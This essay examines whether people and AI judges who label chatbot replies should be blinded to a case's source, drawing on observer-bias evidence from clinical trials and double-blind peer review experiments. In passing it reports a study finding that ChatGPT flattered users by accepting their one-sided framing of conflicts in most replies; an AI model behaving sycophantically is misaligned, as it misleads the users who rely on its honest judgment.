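# Should annotators know where a case came from when they make value-laden judgments?

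## What would annotators be blinded to, and why does it matter?

Companies that build chatbots, and researchers who study them, need someone to judge what the chatbots write. An annotator reads a case, typically one reply and the conversation before it, and assigns a label such as "harmful" or "acceptable", a rating, or a preference between two replies. Sometimes a model, called an AI judge, does this job instead. Each case has a provenance, which is the set of facts about where it came from, such as which model wrote it, who typed the question, and what an earlier annotator decided. Blinding means withholding chosen parts of the provenance from whoever judges the case. The term comes from medical research, where Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, define it as withholding information "that has the potential to influence study results". They treat blinding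 as a matter of degree, since a study can benefit from hiding only some facts from some people.

### What the labels are for

Human and AI annotators label the data that models train on, supply the reward signal (a score that pushes a model towards some replies and away from others) and make it possible to evaluate the finished model, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues explain in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). An experiment in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the labels. Researchers trained a safety classifier, a model that sorts prompts by how harmful they are, on the same prompts and by the same procedure, once with a public dataset's original labels and once with new human ones. The new labels raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by a small amount, from 0.800 to 0.811.

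Labels also serve as evidence that a product is safe. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental distress. They found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI did not state there whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. If they did know, their expectations of a newer model could explain part of the improvement, and the published figures don't show how much. AI judges do similar work on a larger scale. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), grading models checked replies for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of replies that passed rose from 27% in the August version to 93% in the October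 one.

### Labels without an answer key

Labels such as "harmful", "fair" and "respectful" are value-laden. Their correct use depends partly on moral or social judgment, and reasonable people who have read the same instructions apply them differently. By contrast, an annotator can look up whether a reply gives the right boiling point for ethanol.

Oesterling and colleagues studied this in DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which 123 people each judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Some annotators had misread the task and marked a reply unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even where the chatbot had answered well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The safety experts who supplied the reference labels had called such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues grant that the objection has merit, because the policy did not settle the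 point. Judgments also differed between groups of people. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and steered the talk towards Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call that reply unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

Experts have this problem too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. They did not know which model had written each reply, but their agreement was still poor. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from measurement error. On one factor, whether the reply was clear about the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist gave 92%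 of the replies a 2 out of 5, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical outlook that explained their scores. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability harms, found a milder version of this pattern. Its four annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order but differed on how severe they were, and each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability.

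Blinding does not make annotators agree, and it cannot supply the answer key that value-laden judgments lack, though the lack of a key is a large part of the reason to consider blinding. If a teacher favours certain pupils when marking arithmetic, anyone can catch it by marking the papers again. But when an annotator is a little harsher on replies from a company they distrust, each label still looks like a defensible judgment, and a second annotator who shares the distrust will confirm it.

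### The kinds of provenance

Several quite different facts fall under the heading of provenance, and an organiser can hide or show most of them separately.

- Human or AI author. A legal memo may be the work of a lawyer or of a language model.
- Model and developer. A reply may come from GPT-5 or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the eight models that Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared for harmfulness.
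- Origin of the prompt. A real user may have typed it, researchers may have invented it (as Jafari and colleagues did), or an adversarial tester may have written it to provoke a bad answer. All 726 prompts in the study by Ford and colleagues came from such testers, known as red teamers.
- Identity of the user or author. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller might come from a nurse or from a fifteen-year-old.
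- Deployment setting. Developers reach a model through a programming interface, and the public mostly through a website or app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that ChatGPT went along with a user's one-sided framing of a conflict in 63% of replies through the first channel and about 93% through the second.
- Earlier labels. In *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of hazardous content hidden inside models, an AI judge had already scored the material, and the human annotators did not see its score.
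- The study's hypothesis, and the side of the comparison a case belongs to. For *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which compared a targeted change to a model with a random one, an outside annotator worked from a form that left out the name of the condition. The annotator therefore had nothing to ignore.

A source cue is anything that reveals or suggests to an annotator where a case came from. It may be a stated label ("written by GPT-5") or a trait of the text, such as a phrase the source often uses. Stated labels are easy to hide from annotators, but traits are much harder to hide.

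The user's question is part of the case itself. It often shows that a red teamer wrote it, but an annotator can rarely judge a reply without it. The DICES annotators who blamed the chatbot for the user's behaviour needed clearer instructions, and they couldn't have done the task if the user's words had been hidden.

### Two routes from source to label

Suppose an organisation has 200 chatbot replies, 100 from Model A and 100 from Model B, and asks annotators to mark each one harmful or acceptable. The annotators can see the models' names. They mark 30 of Model A's replies as harmful and 20 of Model B's. (The numbers are invented.)

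The source could have produced that ten-point gap in two ways. Model A may write more dangerous replies, and the labels should reflect that, since the annotation is meant to find such differences. But the annotators may also have read that Model A's developer is careless and judged its borderline replies more harshly, regardless of what the text contained. Blinding prevents this effect of knowing the source while preserving differences that come from the text. The two totals, 30 and 20, aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the gap.

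An experiment can measure the direct route by holding the text fixed and varying only the name above it. The resulting quantity is the source-label effect, the difference in average label for the same text under two randomly assigned source labels:

source-label effect = average of Y(text, "Model A") − average of Y(text, "Model B")

Y is 1 if the annotator marks the reply harmful and 0 if not, and both averages run over the same set of texts. One person cannot judge the same reply afresh twice, so each of the 200 replies goes to two annotators. One of them, chosen at random, sees "Model A" above the reply and the other sees "Model B", regardless of who wrote it. That yields 200 labels under each name. If annotators mark 58 replies harmful under "Model A" and 42 under "Model B", the effect is 29% minus 21%, or 8 percentage points. The quality of the replies cannot explain the difference, because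 both sets contain the same replies. Chance could explain some of it, because with this few labels a gap of three or four points would be unremarkable even if the names had no influence.

This measure can understate bias. The average can be zero even when annotators have strong prejudices, if half distrust one developer and half distrust the other. The effect may also occur almost entirely in borderline cases, where it could be large even though the average is small.

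The direct route is a source of error when the labelling rule covers only the text. Under some rules, however, a fact about the source is part of what the annotator has to judge. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. An annotator would have to know that an AI wrote the reply to apply that standard.

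### What researchers hide at present

Hiding the model's name is already common when people compare AI outputs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a prominent example from OpenAI, tests how well AI models do professional work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by a human professional and some by models. They also received the request and any reference files. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts weighed style, structure and relevance as well as correctness, which left room for taste, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The graders judged the work of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

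OpenAI's own models were among the competitors, and professionals have a stake in whether AI can match them. Both are good reasons to hide who wrote what. The organisers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content of the work alone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised some of the models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Blinding of this kind hides the name but only some of the other cues, though how much that matters is a separate question.

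The study by Klem and Peters measured sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or side with them, in replies to posts in which people ask an online forum whether they were in the wrong. An AI judge scored the replies, and two human annotators checked a sample of 100. The humans saw the user's post, the reply and the scoring rubric, but not which model had answered, whether the reply came through the programming interface or the consumer one, or any other data about it. Hiding the interface mattered most because the study compared the two, and an annotator who expected more flattery from the consumer product might have rated its replies as more sycophantic. The two annotators agreed on 74 to 83% of the replies, depending on the kind of sycophancy. The AI judge flagged problems more often, finding that 53% of the sample accepted the user's framing, compared with 31% and 36% for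 the two humans.

Ford and colleagues' study is the closest to the example of the 200 replies, but it is far larger. Its annotators gave 82,256 ratings of harm without knowing which model had written a reply or whether the prompt had included an image. They could not rate replies to prompts they had written, which suggests that at least some of them were red teamers and knew that the prompts were hostile. In *SHARD* (2026), crowd workers chose the more helpful and the more harmless of two replies without knowing which model had written either one. Jafari and colleagues hid the model but not that an AI had written every reply, and they note that the psychiatrists' prior views on whether AI belongs in mental health care helped shape the ratings.

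These studies could all fairly describe their annotators as blind, but they hid different things. For the 200 replies, the model's name seems easy to withhold, since annotators do not need it to tell whether a reply is harmful. The user's age is harder to withhold because it could determine whether an answer about painkillers is acceptable, though it would matter much less for a politeness label. An organiser can also withhold a fact temporarily and disclose it after the annotator has recorded a first label. Whether annotators should know where a case came from therefore depends on which facts would be hidden, for which label, and until when.

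## What happens in clinical trials when outcome assessors know the treatment?

Medical researchers have long studied how a judgment changes when the person who makes it knows where a case came from. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to an old one, a placebo or nothing. An outcome assessor then judges how each patient fared, for instance whether a wound has closed or how severe a depression still is. The assessor is the closest thing in medicine to an annotator, and the treatment corresponds to the model's name.

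### Patients and assessors

A trial can blind the patients, the clinicians who treat them, the assessors, or any combination of these, and each kind of blinding protects against a different problem. Monaghan and colleagues point out that patients who know their treatment may expect more or less of it, follow the trial's rules less closely or seek help elsewhere. Staff who know may give one group more attention. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, call such differences in care performance bias and distinguish it from ascertainment bias, another name for observer bias, which arises when the outcome is measured. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, make the same distinction, classing a patient's knowledge with departures from the intended treatment and an assessor's knowledge with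 errors of measurement.

An annotator's beliefs about a model can bias their rating of a finished reply but can't change the reply itself. A user who rates an answer to their own question is more like a patient reporting their own pain, because the same person receives the treatment and judges it.

This separation also means that a trial can blind its assessors when everybody else knows the treatment, as in most trials of surgery or psychotherapy, but many trials don't. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 258 trials from four leading medical journals. In 152 of them, at least some patients or clinicians knew the treatment. Of those, 125 needed someone to assess the main outcome, and blinded assessment was infrequent.

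### The same patients, judged twice

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients, and only one set knew the treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. In one trial of fillers for facial folds, an unblinded clinician inspected the patients in person while three blinded evaluators worked from photographs. Most outcomes required personal judgment, such as how severe a patient's angina was or whether a fracture had healed.

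For each trial, the reviewers worked out the effect of the treatment twice, once from each set of assessments. They expressed it as an odds ratio. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 favours the new treatment. They then compared the two results:

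ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better to the assessors who knew about it. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the treatment exaggerated the odds ratios by an average of 36%. The share of patients whom assessors misjudged was much smaller. When measured with ratios of proportions instead of odds, the exaggeration was 22%.

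Trials that use rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness, show the same tendency. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors found an effect 68% larger than blinded ones did. The interval runs from 14% to 230%, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size. The percentage is large partly because blinded assessors found a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Unblinded assessors found an effect larger by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

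By 2024, searches had found 66 trials that could compare blinded with unblinded assessors, with 9,451 patients in 18 specialties. In the 43 with usable results, the average ratio of odds ratios was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 29%. Imputing the missing data for the other 23 made little difference. The collection includes trials from the earlier reviews, so 0.71 is a better estimate of the same quantity, not an independent confirmation. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) also pooled existing reviews in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, so their estimate of 0.69 for subjective outcomes isn't independent either. They rated the certainty of that evidence as high.

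Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors were generous to both groups of patients, but more so to the treated group. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated group and 18% fewer in the control group. If annotators behave the same way, someone organising annotation who checks only for harshness towards a disliked model could miss extra leniency towards a favoured one.

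Individual trials varied widely, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared oral and intravenous versions of a drug for an eye infection, the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the older, intravenous version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average ratio to correct the results of an unblinded trial. Monaghan and colleagues also doubt that any analysis can reliably remove such a bias afterwards. Correction would probably be even harder in annotation, because trial assessors mostly hope that the new treatment works, whereas annotators may admire a developer, distrust it or have no opinion.

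### How few labels it takes

In the 12 trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors reached the same verdict on 78% of patients in the median trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that the bias would disappear if the unblinded verdicts were changed for a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out. In a trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, changing the verdicts on two of the 140 patients would have been enough.

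The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with the 200 chatbot replies. Suppose that annotators who cannot see the models' names mark 20 of Model B's 100 replies as harmful. The odds of harm are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Annotators who can see the name, and who think well of the developer, change five of those 20 labels to "acceptable". The odds are now 15 to 85, or about 0.176, and

0.176 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 0.71

If Model A's labels don't change, the odds ratio between the two models shifts by this factor too. Changing five of Model B's labels, or 5% of them, therefore produces a bias as large as the average in the 43 trials. If Model A has 30 harmful replies, its gap to Model B grows from 10 percentage points to 15.

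Collecting more labels would not solve the problem. With 2,000 replies from each model and the same proportion of changed labels, the comparison would be just as distorted, and the narrower margin of error would make it look more trustworthy.

High agreement between assessors does little to protect against bias either. In the trials that used rating scales, the largest bias occurred on a scale with a reported reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The agreement between graders in GDPval is likewise compatible with no source bias or a good deal of it, because an overall agreement rate does not show whether the disagreements lean towards one source.

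### Why comparisons between trials found less

There is also serious evidence on the other side. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a study known as MetaBLIND, compared trials that had blinded their assessors with trials that had not, rather than comparing two assessors' judgments of the same patients. The trials came from published meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on one medical question. For subjective outcomes, there were 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, about half of them with blinded assessors. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18, so the study found no average difference. The result surprised the researchers, and they still recommend blinding until someone has replicated the study.

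Unlike MetaBLIND, other comparisons between trials suggest that unblinded assessors exaggerate treatment effects. Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 studies of assessor blinding, covering at least 1,579 trials, and got 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). They rated the certainty as low because of risk of bias and imprecision. Comparisons within trials gave a similar estimate of 0.86, with moderate certainty. The exaggeration disappeared when they restricted the between-trial analysis to adjusted results, but that left only one study. Its 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials match MetaBLIND's, so it should not count as a second null result.

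Several things could make the two designs disagree. Trials that blind their assessors also differ from other trials in other ways, which can confound the comparison. In MetaBLIND, the odds of having properly concealed the random allocation were three times as high for trials with blinded assessors. Poorer methods usually inflate a treatment's effect, so this confounding should make a lack of blinding look worse than it is. But Moustgaard and colleagues describe how confounding could also have the opposite effect. Trials under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they take the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller effects, which would hide the exaggeration from unblinded assessment. The difference between blinded and unblinded trials would also be smaller if some supposedly blinded assessors had worked out the treatment.

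Both estimates are also imprecise. MetaBLIND's interval includes an exaggeration of up to 14%, and the interval from the 43 trials goes as low as 8%, so an average bias of around 10% would fit both.

The averages may also come from different kinds of assessors. Assessors with no stake in the result have little reason to favor either side, so a collection of trials with many of them would show a small average bias even if committed assessors were badly biased. Few trials have two sets of assessors, and researchers may be more likely to use two where they already suspect a problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues think their sample mixes neutral and predisposed assessors. If so, the bias among the predisposed assessors is larger than 36%.

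The within-trial comparison is the closer model for annotation. Like the experiment with swapped model names, it measures how the judgment of one case changes when the judge learns its source. The equivalent of MetaBLIND would be to compare published chatbot evaluations that hid the model's name with those that did not. These evaluations would also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of the name. The 21 trials with within-trial comparisons each had at least one possible confounder too, such as the photographs in the trial of facial fillers, though none clearly affected the results. Swapping only the name above a reply avoids such confounders.

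The size of the bias is harder to apply to annotation. A crowd worker who has never heard of either developer resembles a neutral assessor, so MetaBLIND's result may be a fair guide to the effect of hiding the developers' names. An employee who grades their own company's model against a competitor's has a stake in the result, and 0.71 could understate their bias.

The trials only weakly support the idea that value-laden labels are especially vulnerable because they leave so much to judgment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had two reviewers score how subjective each outcome was, mostly from copies of the trial reports with the comparisons blanked out. The average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. These 21 trials also included no fully objective outcomes, such as deaths, so they could hardly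 show how much more bias there is in subjective ones. In MetaBLIND the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction, again with wide intervals, and the collection of 66 trials showed no clear link between subjectivity and bias.

### Bias without a true outcome

Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe observer bias as a systematic departure of assessments from the truth. That definition makes sense for a fracture, which has either healed or not, regardless of the assessor's hopes. Even a psychiatrist's rating of depression is an attempt to measure something about the patient. But a value-laden label may have no true answer from which an assessment could depart.

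The trial reviews compared assessors who knew the treatment with assessors who did not, and used the blinded verdict as the standard rather than measuring either verdict against the truth. This is reasonable in a trial because the treatment's name has no bearing on whether a bone has healed. People organising annotation can use the same method when the hidden fact is equally irrelevant to the label, and can then call its influence an error without knowing which label is right. The method fails for relevant facts, such as the user's age in the painkiller example, because a difference between blinded and unblinded labels would not be evidence of error.

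Blinding also protects less against an annotator's values than against a trial assessor's strictness. Random allocation gives a trial two similar groups of patients, so an unusually strict assessor who doesn't know the treatment will be about equally strict with both. But chatbots differ in style, so an annotator who dislikes a warm, chatty tone will mark down whichever model writes that way, whether or not they know which model it is. Whether that makes the label faulty depends on the instructions.

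### When patients can give the treatment away

Keeping outcome assessors blind is hard in psychotherapy trials because they have to talk to patients, who know whether they had therapy. A patient may mention a therapist or use a concept learned in treatment. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed how 52 recent trials in leading psychiatry journals dealt with this problem. Assessors were blind in 44 of the trials, according to the published reports, but only 27 of those reports explained how the researchers kept them blind.

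The most common approach was to reduce the risk that patients would disclose their treatment, often by asking them not to and reminding them at each assessment. In one trial, a separate, unblinded researcher collected the single measure that would have revealed the treatment. Other teams housed assessors and therapists in different places, or sent assessors out of meetings before anyone discussed treatment. Many recorded each time an assessor learned a patient's treatment, and in 11 trials the team had a way to restore blinding, usually by sending a different assessor to later appointments. Some also asked assessors to guess the treatment, though researchers dispute what such guesses can show.

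In two trials, the teams recorded the assessment interviews. If a patient said something that revealed their treatment, the team removed that passage and gave the recording to a new rater. This remedy suits annotation particularly well. If a chatbot mentions its own name in a reply, an organiser could remove the name and give the reply to a new annotator, provided that the name doesn't matter to the label.

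The review records which precautions researchers reported but doesn't assess how well they worked, and most of the reports that gave any detail described only one method. In half of the 52 trials, the main outcome was a questionnaire that patients filled in about themselves. Blinding the staff who collected the questionnaires may have kept them from influencing the answers, but the patients were the ones judging the outcome, and they usually knew which treatment they had received.

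## Does hiding authors' names make peer review fairer or better?

Before a journal publishes a paper or a conference accepts a talk, other researchers judge whether the work is sound, new and important. Competent reviewers weigh those qualities differently, and unlike an assessor examining a fracture, they have no correct answer to find. Peer review is therefore a closer precedent than medicine for labels such as "harmful" or "fair".

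In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers, so it alone withholds provenance from the person who judges. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, cite a survey of 553 journals in which 58% used double-blind review and 37% single-blind. Journals still disagree about double-blind review; under the American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy*, for example, referees see the author's name.

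### A Nobel laureate and his unknown co-author

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied the author's name shown to reviewers of a single finance paper. Two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written it. Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same university, so the institution's prestige could not affect the comparison. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which was not available online. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

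The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an invitation that didn't name the author. Any who learned the name first learned it from the manuscript.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The rejection rate was 43 percentage points higher when reviewers saw Inoua's name than when they saw Smith's. Compared with showing no name, Smith's name lowered the rate by about 26 points and Inoua's raised it by about 17. An experiment that swapped the names of two chatbots would likewise need a third group of annotators who saw no name, to distinguish a bonus for one chatbot from a penalty for the other.

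Reviewers also gave Smith's version higher marks on all six of the journal's specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures were appropriate. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone raises ratings of qualities the rater knows little about. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, who would never learn their names. If this also happens in annotation, splitting "harmful" into narrower questions will not stop a developer's reputation from affecting the answers.

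The experiment used one paper and an extreme difference in fame, so the 43-point gap doesn't show how large the effect typically is. The penalty for the unknown author may also be smaller in practice. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

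### A three-year trial with real submissions

The journal *Functional Ecology* tested blinding on all 3,739 papers it received between 2019 and 2022, of which 1,432 went out for review. All authors had to submit an anonymous manuscript, and the journal then added a title page with the authors' details to a random half. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) reports that papers from wealthier countries received higher scores and more invitations to revise when reviewers could see who had written them. Papers from poorer countries fared about the same either way. Being identified gave a similar advantage to authors from countries with high English proficiency, but not to others.

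Hiding names had no effect on differences between men and women. Women's papers did as well as men's, or slightly better, under both systems. The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the names on 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health with names suggesting a Black or white man or woman. The experiment found no bias by race or gender, but all 48 proposals had already won funding, so reviewers may have been less likely to show prejudice than they would with a doubtful proposal.

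The advantage for authors from wealthy countries persuaded the journal's owner, the British Ecological Society, to make double-blind review mandatory, starting with *Functional Ecology*. The society announced the change in *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*. Fox advises against letting authors choose whether to be anonymous, because those who benefit from being named are less likely to hide their names.

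Status may matter most for authors at mid-ranked institutions. Largent and Snodgrass describe an experiment, published by Blank in 1991, in which the *American Economic Review* sent every other submission for double-blind review for two years. Blinding made no difference to authors from the top-ranked departments or from the lowest-ranked universities and colleges. Authors from institutions in between had lower acceptance rates when their names were hidden, in some cases by more than seven percentage points.

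### The same submissions, reviewed both ways

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, used a design closer to the medical trials with two sets of assessors. They randomly assigned more than 100 reviewers to see or not see the authors' names on 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Every submission received at least three blinded and three unblinded reviews.

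Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with senior co-authors. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists over full professors, and rated Asian first authors lower relative to white ones. These preferences weakened or disappeared under double-blind review. According to the study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, if the organisers had chosen the 108 best-rated submissions, 19 would have had an Asian first author using the single-blind scores, compared with 29 using the double-blind scores.

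The results for gender are less clear. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, and after adjustment for other traits the gap was larger when names were hidden. But a higher proportion of men among the co-authors was associated with lower ratings under double-blind review than under single-blind. By a simple count, women also did slightly better when names were hidden. They would have been first authors of 39 of the top 108 submissions under double-blind review and 35 under single-blind. They were first authors of 46% of all submissions. Reviewers who cannot see names can still prefer topics or styles more common among men, but these differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

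The findings on the other biases are also uncertain. In a conventional analysis that corrected for the number of comparisons, there were no statistically significant differences in how the two systems treated gender, race and seniority. A statistical model that let authors' traits count differently under the two systems also predicted the ratings no better than a simpler one. The ten additional Asian first authors illustrate what a small shift in ratings can do, but they are weak evidence that the same change would occur at another conference.

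*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports a similar experiment at a neuroscience conference. Each of the 657 submissions went to two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not, from a pool of 245. On a ten-point scale, students scored 0.53 points below more senior applicants when reviewers saw names, and 0.18 below when they did not. The gap between applicants from the top 20 institutions and those from lower-ranked ones shrank from 0.79 to 0.54 when names were hidden, although this change was only marginally significant. Gender gaps did not change significantly.

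Knowing the names seems to have hurt students at the neuroscience conference and helped student first authors at the other. The comparison groups differ, since Pleskac and colleagues measured students against full professors. Even so, an organiser can't assume that source bias always favours established researchers. Uchida later asked reviewers at the neuroscience conference what they expected of each submission. Most of the penalty for students came from considerations other than the paper's quality, particularly how good a talk they would give, and some came from mistaken beliefs about quality. Neither factor explained the advantage of prestigious institutions.

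### Why the two systems chose different papers

Pleskac and colleagues found that the two sets of reviews agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. Two random selections of 108 submissions from the 530 would share about 20%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Two groups of reviewers who had both seen the names would also have disagreed, because individual reviewers react differently to the same paper, so it would be a mistake to attribute the remaining 60% to the names. Uchida estimated that switching the neuroscience conference from named to blind scores would have displaced 30% of the papers it would otherwise have accepted. About 25 of those 30 percentage points came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular papers, and only about five from changes in how reviewers in general would score the paper. In *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science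 Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Pleskac calls variability between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw" and suggests a lottery among the best submissions.

Noise also weakens some famous evidence for status bias. In 1982, as Largent and Snodgrass recount, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and less prestigious affiliations. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. Journals that turn down most submissions, on the advice of reviewers who often disagree, would probably have rejected several of these papers anyway.

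Both individual quirks and shared bias affect annotators' labels, and they need different remedies. If each reply gets a single label that goes straight into training data, adding a second annotator may improve that label more than blinding would. Blinding matters more in a comparison of two models over thousands of replies, because the individual quirks largely average out while a shared bias remains.

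### What reviewers can still tell

Removing authors' names from a paper doesn't always hide their identity, because the paper contains other clues. In a randomised trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), a medical journal sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers and removed the names from one copy. Blinding succeeded for 73% of the reviewers. The blinded reviews were somewhat better, averaging 3.5 for quality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the others.

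At *Functional Ecology*, about 60% of the reviewers who received anonymous papers said they knew or suspected who had written them, and 90% of those guesses were at least partly right. So roughly 54% of reviewers had some correct idea of the source. Reviewers based their guesses on the research location, the species, the methods and the references. Fox still found a large difference between the two systems, perhaps because a suspicion influences a reviewer less than a printed name does, and because about 40% of reviewers had no suspicion at all.

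Blinding was more effective at the neuroscience conference, where most reviewers who chose to guess an author guessed wrong. The results were similar for the 83% of submissions that nobody could have found online. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show whether blinding has become easier or harder since 1990. A proper measure of leakage also has to allow for lucky guesses.

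Cues such as wording can also influence reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray studied grant proposals to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017. Reviewers did not see the applicants' names, but women still received significantly lower scores. The topics, the reviewers and the applicants' earlier achievements could not explain the gap. It was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the wording of the titles and descriptions.

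Perhaps reviewers rewarded a way of writing that was more common among men. The study didn't compare blinded proposals with named ones, so it shows only that a gender gap can persist without names, not that blinding moved a bias from names to words. Similarly, hiding a case's source wouldn't remove an annotator's dislike of a chatty tone.

### Is an author's record useful evidence?

The main argument for showing names is that they carry information. A 2008 *Nature* editorial, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, held that knowing the author helps referees tell "a muddy technical explanation" from poor experimental technique. Referees can also check more easily whether the paper goes beyond the author's earlier work. Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) want blinding to be the default in peer review, but they accept in *No Peeking* that past performance may sometimes be a strong signal of a new manuscript's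 quality. If so, it would seem odd for hiding names to make reviewers more accurate.

One reply is that a visible name makes reputation count twice. Suppose a paper deserves 5 out of 10 on its text, while the author's record suggests a 9. A reviewer who sees the name averages the two and reports a 7. The editor, who also knows the name, averages that 7 with the 9 and gets 8. Each gave the record half the weight, but it has three quarters of the weight in the final score. A second reviewer who does the same will seem to confirm the first independently. If the reviewers hadn't seen the name, the editor could have counted the record once and chosen its weight.

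This reply concerns how people combine evidence, and it would be much weaker if named reviews were more accurate. Uchida tested that by counting each submission's citations five years later. Blind and named scores predicted citations equally well. Papers chosen by blind review were about as successful as those chosen with names, and the analysis ruled out an average loss from blinding of more than about five citations per paper, against an overall mean of 26. The test's design favored named review, because reviewers saw only a two-page summary, which left many gaps that an author's record could fill, and because well-known authors may attract citations whatever the quality of the work.

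Pleskac and colleagues reached a similar result with cruder measures. The two kinds of review predicted eventual publication about equally well, but neither predicted how good the accepted talks were, perhaps partly because only highly rated submissions became talks.

Reputations have some basis. In Uchida's data, papers from top-20 institutions later received 33 citations on average, compared with 20 for the rest. But the blind reviewers had also scored those papers higher, which suggests that they could already get from the text much of what they might have inferred from the institution's name. Largent and Snodgrass describe a trial at a paediatrics journal in which blinded reviewers gave better scores to senior authors with more publications, but reviewers who knew the authors' names did not.

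A chatbot developer's record can be useful in the same limited way. If its earlier models often gave dangerous medical advice, an organiser has good reason to test the new one on more medical questions. But that record does not make a particular reply about painkillers more harmful than the same reply from a competitor's model.

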